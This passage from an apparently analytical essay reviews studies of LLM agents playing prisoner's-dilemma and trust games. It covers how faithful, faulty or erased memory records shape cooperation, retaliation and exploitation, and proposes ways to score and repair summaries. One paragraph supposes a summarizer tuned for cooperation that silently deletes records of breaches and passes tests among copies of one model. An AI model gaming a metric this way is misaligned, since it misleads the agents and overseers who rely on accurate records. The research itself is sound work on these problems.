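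In a three-player game about contributing to a shared pool, the results were less consistent. A GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw 2 rounds contributed 37.7% of the time, while its two partners, which saw 80, contributed 5.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that even one agent with a long record spreads distrust through a group. That doesn't hold for Llama-4-Scout. Groups in which all three agents saw 2 rounds cooperated 82.6% of the time, and groups with one or two long-record agents cooperated slightly more often, at 88.7% and 90.1%. Cooperation fell to 45.8% only when all three had the long record, and that figure varied widely between runs.

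The two-player result suggests that differences between agents' records can matter in an agent society even if no record contains anything false. Ben may act as if a quarrel is over because his memory no longer includes it, while Ada is still responding to it.

### Mentioning a defection without punishing it

An accurate record doesn't always lead to retaliation. Liu and colleagues report that when models could see 80 past rounds, some of the stronger ones, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning and still cooperated at high rates. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B cooperated much less.

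Agents' written reasoning suggests that they summarize a long record themselves before they act, so even an agent given a complete event log may base its decision on a summary. In one game, a Qwen agent noted that players had deviated in several rounds, concluded that they usually cooperated, and cooperated. In another, a Gemma agent with an equally long list concluded that its partner consistently defected and saw no reason to stop defecting itself. When shown only two rounds, Gemma had been willing to cooperate after a defection to break the pattern.

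As the record grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand words in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. Defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" changed little, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of interest in future cooperation without a rise in suspicion. Counting words is a crude method, though, since "mutual" also appears in "mutual defection".

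Agents often cooperated more when they were asked for a decision without written reasoning. In the Trust Game with 80 real rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated on every move when it gave only its decision, and on 6.9% of moves when it reasoned first. But Gemma cooperated less without reasoning (0.1% of the time) than with it (9.5%). The same event can therefore affect two agents, or one agent under two prompts, very differently, so the number of errors in a summary isn't enough to predict how much retaliation will follow.

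### When agents can walk away

Agents in a society may also respond to a bad record by avoiding the partner. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) put 100 agents on a simulated plane, where each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with any others nearby. At each step an agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move. Its prompt included its neighbours' current moves and an accurate list of up to three past meetings with each of them.

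| Past meetings shown | Cooperation (%) | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

These agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model from Google. They gathered in stable, cooperative groups when the list contained no past meetings, but scattered and mostly defected when it contained three. In this game, mutual defection costs each player one point and being exploited costs two. An agent with no neighbours loses nothing, so the agents had a good reason to leave. If a summary wrongly accuses Ben, the other agents may stop dealing with him, and a count of retaliatory acts would not include that harm.

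Hishiki and colleagues also ran a sentiment classifier, which scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), on the sentences in which agents referred to the past. The average score fell from about +0.85 with no past meetings listed to −0.45 with three. The change could reflect how the games had gone, because agents surrounded by defectors have more bad events to report. The researchers repeated the analysis on the first 30 of 500 steps, before the groups had settled, and found a smaller fall, from about +0.4 to −0.1. A fall this early makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since agents could already have met defectors by then.

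One version of the study also reports the opposite trend for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Its cooperation rose from 28% with no listed meetings to 77% with three, and its references to the past became less negative. A revised version omits the Gemma results pending further validation, so the contrast between the two models is not yet established.

### Erasing a defector's record

The experiments so far mostly involve agents that might cooperate if their partners did. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) instead had four commercial models from OpenAI and Google play 20 rounds against a script that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from the agent's record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. They also tested agents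 that had no record of earlier rounds.

For agents that did have a record, the next table shows the change in cooperation rate from the first 14 rounds to the last 6.

| What happened to the record | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −10.0 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | −4.2 |
| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −7.0 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −9.2 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse of cooperation. Their table doesn't support this, because the agents whose records stayed intact had the largest decline. Most of the decline also comes from including the first round in the average for the earlier period. All the agents with a record cooperated in that round, before they knew anything about the opponent, and then almost all stopped. Without that round, the mean decline across the four conditions shrinks from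 7.6 points to about 1.2.

The study shows that deleting the defections restored little cooperation. It is weaker evidence about partial records, because the opponent defected in every round, so the last three rounds showed the same behavior as the last seven. The researchers ran each combination of model and settings only three times and report no significance tests.

One possible reason for the failure is that some agents also wrote reflections after their moves, and the deletion left these in place. An agent could have lost the list of defections but kept its own conclusion that the opponent couldn't be trusted. Among agents whose opponents' defections were deleted, cooperation fell by 9.3 points with reflections and 0.8 points without. However, the gap was already 5 points when the record was left intact, and the researchers never tested deleting the reflections.

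The idea still deserves a proper test, because agents in the society built by Akkil and colleagues have both an event record and diaries. Correcting "Cal took 25 units" in the event record would not remove "Cal is a thief" from the diaries.

### How much carries over to summaries

No known experiment compares how the same agents act after receiving a full log, a faithful summary and a distorted summary. The replacement test by Liu and colleagues comes closest. It shows convincingly that content matters, but replacement differs from summarization in several ways. Liu and colleagues list strategic summarization as a topic for future work.

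The first difference is that the invented record repeated itself, with up to 78 nearly identical lines, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. At the end of one 500-round game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent had stopped reasoning and just copied out the previous round before repeating its move. This kind of copying may explain some of the effect of the invented rounds. A summary would make the same claim in one sentence, such as "Ben has nearly always cooperated", which offers no pattern to continue. Nobody has compared the sentence with the list, but the sentence could have more influence because it states the conclusion for the agent.

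The false part was also always the oldest part. A record with 40 invented rounds followed by 40 real ones barely changed Gemma's behaviour. This could mean that an error must affect most of a record before it matters, or that agents mainly respond to recent events. If recent events matter most, a compaction error about the start of the season might do little harm as long as the latest weeks are accurate.

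The listed moves also needed no interpretation, unlike withdrawals from the water store. Each was either cooperation or defection, and the list showed who made it. The experiments included no promises, excuses or apologies, and didn't test misattribution.

Liu and colleagues made hostile records friendlier, but they never inserted false accusations, meaning defections that hadn't happened, into the record of a cooperating pair. This is a serious gap because, according to the theory, false accusations are the errors that start feuds. The low cooperation with long, true records suggests that some models would react badly, but an agent might also dismiss one bad entry among many good ones.

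The main results come from open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters that played fixed games. Stronger models might question an implausibly friendly record or forgive more easily. They might also exploit a forgetful partner more skilfully.

### Accuracy and cooperation can conflict

A high cooperation rate can include a lot of exploitation, so cooperation shouldn't be the only goal. If it were, the replacement test would seem to justify lying to agents about their past. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose one pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while in another pair one agent always cooperates and the other always defects. Both pairs have a cooperation rate of 50%, but the agents in the first earn an average of 2 points each per round, while those in the second earn 0 and 5.

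The Trust Game results show signs of the same problem. When both Gemma agents saw only two real rounds, they cooperated in 51.2% of their moves and earned an average of 8.59 points per round. If they had always made the same move as each other, they would have earned only about 7.1 points at that rate of cooperation. Given the game's payoffs, one agent must have defected while the other cooperated in more than a third of the rounds. They may have taken turns defecting, or one may have been taking advantage of the other. Liu and colleagues don't report the two players' rates separately, and they report no earnings for the altered records. Gemma's 84% cooperation rate with 78 invented rounds could therefore include one-sided defections in anywhere from none to nearly a third of the rounds.

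Self-play makes this danger hard to see, because a false record that leads an agent to trust its partner wrongly does little harm when the partner is a copy of the same model and has been misled in the same way. Ada lacks that protection if her summary hides Ben's breach but Ben remembers it. If he learns that her memory misses more than about a third of his defections, he can gain more by cheating than by cooperating.

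In the study by Monoli and colleagues, games against a scripted opponent that always defected show the harm more clearly. Agents with neither a record nor reflections cooperated in 50% of rounds throughout, far more than agents with a record did, which put them among the best if judged by cooperation alone. But each time they cooperated, they earned 0 points when they could have had 1. The opponent averaged 3 points per round against them, as much as it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. Against agents with a record, it averaged about 1.7 in the first 14 rounds. In this setting, a deletion that "restored" cooperation would have made the agents easier to exploit.

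No experiment has combined the two designs by giving an agent both an invented friendly record and a partner that exploits the agent. The agents in the replacement test could always see at least the last two real rounds, so they might have noticed a new defection and stopped cooperating. It is unknown how quickly they would stop, or whether they would excuse the defection after reading 78 friendly lines.

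A developer who tuned a summarizer to maximize cooperation between agents could end up with one that deletes records of breaches. It would perform well in tests among copies of one model, and the agents could not tell from their own memories that anything was missing.

A truthful record doesn't have to prevent cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from the three-player pool game. In the Trust Game, with 80 real rounds in its context, its cooperation rose from 34.8% to 100%. Changing how an agent responds to its record can therefore increase cooperation as much as changing the record, and the agent keeps the information it needs to ask for compensation or warn others. But nearly all reasoning of this kind ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever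 happens. The researchers tested it only against copies of itself, where an agent that forgives wisely would get the same perfect score as one that never defends itself.

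## How to measure distortion and reduce it

Summaries need to be scored separately, by comparing them with the event log, because a high cooperation rate can't show whether they are accurate. No known benchmark does this for conflicts between AI agents, but research on other kinds of memory provides most of what is needed to build one.

### Scoring a summary against the log

A judge starts by dividing the log into items small enough to check one at a time. The water-store log has nine: Ben's promise, his withdrawal of 10 units, Cal's withdrawal of 14, Ada's consent to it, Ben's withdrawal of 25, his claim that it was an accident, Ada's withdrawal of 20 in reply, Ben's apology, and his return of 5 units. The judge then calculates several scores without combining them.

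| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Retention | Promises and defections in the summary / promises and defections in the log |
| Roles | Retained acts with the right actor and victim / retained acts |
| Order | Pairs of retained events in the right order / all pairs of retained events |
| Severity | Two counts: acts that look milder than in the log, and acts that look graver |
| Inventions | Number of events in the summary that never happened |

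Severity needs separate counts for softened and hardened defections because the two would cancel out in an average. The judge should also match acts by what happened first, and then check the names. Otherwise, if Ben's defection were summarized as "Cal took 25 units," it would count as a lost defection by Ben plus an invented one by Cal, and the roles score would look perfect.

The next table scores the four faulty lines from the start. It has no column for ordering errors because none of the lines reverses the order of two events.

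| Line | Promise | Defection | Actors | Severity | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben took 10 units as promised, Cal took 14 with Ada's consent, and Ada later took 20." | Partly kept | Lost | Right | Too high for Ada, whose act looks unprovoked | 0 |
| "Cal took 25 units and called it an accident." | Lost | Kept | Wrong | As in the log | 0 |
| "Ben accidentally took a little extra, and he and Ada settled it." | Lost | Kept | Right | Too low | 1 (a settlement) |
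| "Ben kept raiding the store and lied about it every time." | Lost | Kept | Right | Too high | 2 (more raids, proven lies) |

A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. Take two longer summaries:

- "Ben promised to take at most 10 units for the season. Cal took 14 with Ada's consent. Ben later took 25, Ada took 20 in reply, and Ben returned 5."
- "Ben promised to take at most 10 units for the season and took 10, and Cal then took 14 with Ada's consent. Cal later took 25 more and called it an accident, Ada took 20 in reply, and Ben apologized and returned 5."

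The top summary leaves out Ben's permitted withdrawal, his excuse and his apology. The bottom summary attributes Ben's breach and excuse to Cal, and makes Cal the target of Ada's reply. Each gets six of nine items right, or 67%, but only the bottom one would lead Ada to punish an innocent agent. With the same three errors in a season's log of 300 items, accuracy would be 99%.

Weights help. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, define a measure for this, where a commitment is anything in the history that could make a later response right or wrong:

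weighted recall = weight of the commitments that survive / weight of all the commitments that matter

If the breach counts for 5 points and each of the other eight items counts for 1, the total is 13. The top summary scores 10/13, or 77%, and the bottom one scores 6/13, or 46%. But a summary that left out the same three items as the bottom one and accused nobody would also score 46%, so the scoring must penalize a false accusation more than an omission.

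Trukhina and Vashkelis do separate contradictions from omissions. Two of their records conflict if they have the same type, subject, relation and scope but incompatible values. That rule would miss the swap between Ben and Cal if the agent were the subject, because "Ben took 25" and "Cal took 25" would then have different subjects. It would catch the swap if the withdrawal were the subject and the agent's name were the value.

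Ramnath and colleagues found that models missed many changes of meaning when judging summaries, so people would need to check at least a sample.

### Finding the stage at fault

Suppose Ada wrongly believes that Ben kept his promise. Her summarizer may have left out the broken promise, her search may have failed to find it, or she may have read about it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Zhu and colleagues tell these faults apart in AgingBench by asking the same questions under three conditions.

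| What the agent reads | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Whatever it retrieves from its own memory | 50 |
| The relevant entries from its own memory, found by a perfect search | 60 |
| The relevant lines of the original history | 90 |

The differences between the rows give the size of each fault:

retrieval error = 60 − 50 = 10

writing error = 90 − 60 = 30

error in use = 100 − 90 = 10

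Together they account for all 50 wrong answers. The perfect search also returns similar entries without marking which one is right, so an agent asked about Ben's promise would still have to tell it apart from promises by others.

A running summary has no retrieval step, since the agent reads all of it. For this kind of memory, Zhu and colleagues compare only the top and bottom conditions and check whether the right answer occurs anywhere in the memory. They count an error as a writing error if the answer is missing and as a reading error if it is present. With a conflict record, the judge has to look for the whole statement, not just the answer. The answer to "Who took the 25 units?" is "Ben", but that name occurs in almost any summary of the quarrel, including the incorrect "Cal took 25 units, and Ben later apologized." A search for the name alone would count this writing error as a reading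 error.

Zhu and colleagues use the result to identify the stage that probably needs repair, not to divide the causes exactly. When their agents searched raw conversations, most errors arose in retrieval, and a stronger model helped much less when it read the search results than when it read the full history. The result can therefore prevent a useless repair, such as giving Ada a better model when her search never returns Ben's promise.

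Direct questions probably make a memory look better than it is. When Zhu and colleagues turned their questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority included a question to the user about the missing detail. In the water store, "Did Ben break a promise?" shows Ada what to look for, unlike "Who should keep the key to the store this week?", which is closer to the decisions she has to make.

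### Testing what a faulty summary does

An experiment on retaliation would keep the acting model, its instructions and the game fixed and change only the history the model reads. This would measure how softened blame affects the agents, complementing the test of base and tuned models proposed earlier, which could explain why summaries soften blame. CONPACT's compliance test already has the same structure as the retaliation experiment, though it concerns users' instructions.

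| History that Ada reads | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The full event log | How she acts with complete information |
| A faithful summary | The effect of condensing alone |
| The same summary with one planted error | The effect of that error |
| The faithful summary in angrier or calmer words | The effect of tone |
| The faulty summary with the correct fact added at the end | Whether a correction undoes the damage |

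All the summaries should be the same length, and some of the logs should show a partner that did nothing wrong. The partner should be a script that follows the true record. Otherwise, an agent acting on a false record could change how the partner behaves and make the record partly true, as could happen in the memory replacement test by Liu and colleagues.

Researchers could script the partner's behavior to test Ada for wrongful retaliation and forgiveness. In one script the partner always cooperates, so if the log also shows that the partner is innocent, any defection by Ada is wrongful retaliation. In another, the partner defects once, apologizes and repays, and forgiveness is measured by how many rounds pass before Ada cooperates again. After the last round, the researchers should ask her whether the partner ever broke a promise. If she answers no, her cooperation wasn't forgiveness, because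 she didn't know that the partner had broken one.

The last script is an exploiter that always defects. Suppose the game lasts 10 rounds with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier. With a faithful summary, Ada expects defection, defects from the start and earns 10 points. With a softened one, she cooperates for four rounds before defecting, and earns 6. The softened summary lowers her score by 4 points and raises the exploiter's from 10 to 26. The researchers should count refusals to deal with the partner separately from retaliation.

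Planted errors would show what effect each kind of mistake has, but not how often it happens. To measure how often, several real summarizers would condense the same logs, judges would score the results, and Ada would play again with those summaries. The experiment should also use more than one acting model. When Wang and colleagues gave histories condensed by the same summarizer to three models, effective retention ranged from 12.8% for Gemma-4-E4B to 27.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

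### Remedies for lost promises

Researchers have developed several methods that could make a conflict record more accurate, but nobody is known to have tested any of them on conflicts between AI agents.

| Remedy | Mainly protects | Tested on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list of standing instructions | Facts, especially promises | Users' instructions to assistants | Doesn't record breaches |
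| Typed records with sources | Facts and attribution | Five cases written by the method's inventors | Longer than an ordinary summary |
| Merging views before writing | The fact that views differ | Film reviews | Loses who held which view |
| Prompt that preserves conflict | Attribution of claims | Two accounts of one historical attack | Can give a false claim equal standing |
| Summary of how a conversation develops | Tone | Online debates between people | Drops most specific claims |

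Keeping a separate list of lasting instructions is the method with the best evidence. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and decide whether it contained an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it did, the model added a one-sentence version to the list, along with the words that supported it. The system compacted the conversation as usual and then attached the list to the summary, so the summarizer could not drop it.

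The list contained 90.3% of the constraints in chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research, while the summaries alone contained 1–12% on average. Compliance in the test with two possible responses rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of chat, and 0.03 seconds for a research history with a single user message.

These conditions were favourable because the standard opening, "For the rest of this session", states the lasting scope that the extractor looks for. Retention also counts only the constraints that the list captured, not its false entries. In an agent society, the extractor would have to read every agent's messages, which would require more processing and create more chances for error.

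The rules for what belongs on the list would also need to change, because they exclude instructions that apply only to the current task. Ben's promise covers the whole season and would qualify, but Ada's consent to a single withdrawal by Cal probably wouldn't. The list could then include the promise but omit the consent, which would make Cal look guilty. The list also doesn't record whether anyone kept a promise, so it needs to be used with a reliable log of withdrawals.

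Context Codec, the method that Trukhina and Vashkelis propose, stores each commitment as a record with fixed fields. For Ben's promise, these might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Constraint |
| Subject and relation | Ben's withdrawals, at most |
| Value | 10 units |
| Force | Must |
| Scope | This season |
| Source | Line 1 of the log |
| Confidence | 0.95 |
| Cost of losing it | High |

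The source is the most useful field in a dispute, because an agent that doubts the record can check the original line. If the extractor has low confidence in an important item, the system also keeps the original message.

Trukhina and Vashkelis measured how many commitments survived summarizing in five short cases with 12 to 15 commitments each. Ordinary prose summaries kept 61% of the commitments on average and cut the length by 68%. Their compact notation kept every commitment but cut the length by only 22%. Carefully structured prose also kept every commitment and cut the length by 24%, so the benefit seems to come from spelling out each commitment, not from the notation. Trukhina and Vashkelis chose the commitments, wrote all the versions and scored them themselves, and they describe the study as a design probe.

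They also name extraction as the main bottleneck, because a promise the extractor misses is never recorded. They consider their notation less suitable as a full replacement for the original text when communication is emotional or high-stakes, and quarrels are often both.

### Remedies for merged views and lost tone

Whether an agent promised or withdrew something has a definite answer, but agents may also disagree about what an act meant. A summarizer can hide that disagreement by choosing one side or by writing as if everyone agreed.

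In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a formula, instead of the model that writes the summary, to decide which opinions the summary should express. They first turned each film review into a list of opinions, such as a good plot or poor pacing. The formula then found the overall set of opinions that disagreed as little as possible with all the reviews together, and a language model put that set into words. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they preserved disagreement. Llama-3.2-3B's summaries scored 1.2 when the model combined the reviews itself and 6.4 when the formula combined them. Qwen3-14B's summaries already scored 6.4 without the formula and rose to 6.7 with it.

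Merging thus made weaker models more dependable, but it suits reviews better than accusations. The merged record keeps opinions but drops the names of those who held them. Merging can also count a repeated claim as several independent ones. Suppose Cal, Dee and Eli claim that Ben took 25 units and Ben denies it. If the formula picks the version with the least total disagreement, the merged record will show that Ben took them, because one agent disputes that version and three dispute the other. This will happen even though Dee and Eli may only be repeating what Cal told them.

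A simpler remedy is to tell the model to leave disputes unresolved. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on the Night Attack of 1462, in which Vlad the Impaler fought the Ottoman army. They paired the claims that conflicted and asked a model in four different ways for a summary. Another model scored the results from 0 to 1.

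| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and don't resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Given the plain request, the model often adopted one side's version. Each of the three more careful instructions prevented most of this, so the differences among them mean little, especially since the test covered one historical event and used a model as judge. The highest-scoring instruction also asks for almost exactly what the judge was scoring, because Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that attributes each claim without endorsing it.

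A summary should report both accounts of Ben's motives, because the log doesn't show which is true: "Ada says Ben took the 25 units on purpose, and Ben says it was an accident." But the log does show how much he took, so a summary that gave his denial the same weight as the store's records would mislead Ada. Creanga and colleagues warn about this kind of false balance and recommend combining such prompts with fact-checking.

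Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024), in *How did we get here?*, tried to keep the tone that ordinary summaries lose. They prompted GPT-3.5 to describe how debates on Reddit were developing, including changes in tone and the speakers' tactics. They then tested whether a classifier could predict from the summary if a debate would end in a personal attack or other toxic comment. Half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 67.3% of the time with these summaries, 58.3% with ordinary ones and 60.0% with the transcripts. People were equally accurate with summaries and transcripts, but needed 31 to 45 seconds with a summary and 132 with a transcript.

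In one of their examples, two people arguing about capitalism became hostile, then one apologized, the other accepted, and they carried on calmly. The ordinary summary covered the arguments about capitalism and left out the quarrel. GPT-3.5's summary of the conversation's dynamics mentioned that it had become heated but left out the apology. Only the human-written summary included both the hostility and the apology. In a sample of 20 debates, 75% of the human summaries mentioned a change of tone, compared with 50% of the machine ones.

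These summaries leave out specific claims on purpose, so they can't replace a record of promises and withdrawals. Adding a line such as "Ada grew angrier after each of Ben's excuses" could still help, because the other agents would see that she may retaliate.

### Keeping a fact and acting on it

Even an accurate ledger of promises and breaches may prolong grudges. Liu and colleagues found that agents often became less cooperative as a true record grew longer. If Ada sees every old breach before every decision, she may become harsher even though each entry is correct.

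It is better to store the facts of a breach separately from the decision about it. The ledger might read "Ben took 25 units after using up his limit of 10, returned 5 and still owes 20", while a separate line reads "Share water with Ben, but don't give him the key until he has repaid." When Ben repays, Ada can change the decision and leave the history alone. Deleting the breach would be worse, because Ada could then no longer ask for the water back. An entry like "Ben can't be trusted" mixes fact and decision, so a later reader can't work out what Ben would have to do to regain trust.

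A good ledger also protects Ben, since it includes his apology and repayment. The system could mark a breach as repaired and stop showing it to Ada unless Ben breaks another promise. That brings back the risk of a failed search, so the ledger should keep a running count of his broken promises. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such totals when the memory is written. We don't know whether agents would keep the facts separate from the decision. The experiment with scripted partners could test this by giving Ada the same ledger with and without the separate decision.

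An extractor can also be wrong about what counts as a breach. The safest design is to store promises, consents and acts without labeling any of them a breach, and to compare them only when a decision depends on whether there was one. Some cases will still be doubtful. Wang and colleagues told their extractor to discard anything that wasn't clearly a lasting instruction, which risks losing promises but avoids inventing them. Context Codec instead keeps the original text in these cases, which makes the memory longer.

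If the extractor discards doubtful promises, Ben could learn to exploit this by making vague ones. If he says "I'll try to keep it to around 10", the extractor may never record a promise, and he can take 25 without breaking anything on the list. Discarding doubtful promises does have an advantage, because missed defections do less harm between two tit-for-tat players than false accusations do. If the list only grows, a wrong entry also stays there until somebody adds a correction.

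Agents could avoid conflicting memories by sharing one log, but any error in it would mislead all of them at once, and somebody would have to settle disputes about the entries.

Many entries need no ruling, because the simulation can record how much water each agent took and the original message shows what Ben promised. Disputes about motives can stay open, with each agent's view recorded under its name. Disputes about meaning are harder, such as whether a promise "for the season" still holds in a drought that nobody foresaw. A vote would favour whoever had spread their version most widely, and an agent appointed as judge would have its own allies and its own faulty summary. At the least, a ruling should go into the log as a new entry under the judge's name, so that the original stays readable.

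Private promises are even harder to record, because a shared log must either reveal them to everyone or omit them. If the log omits them, an agent that breaks a promise can deny having made it.
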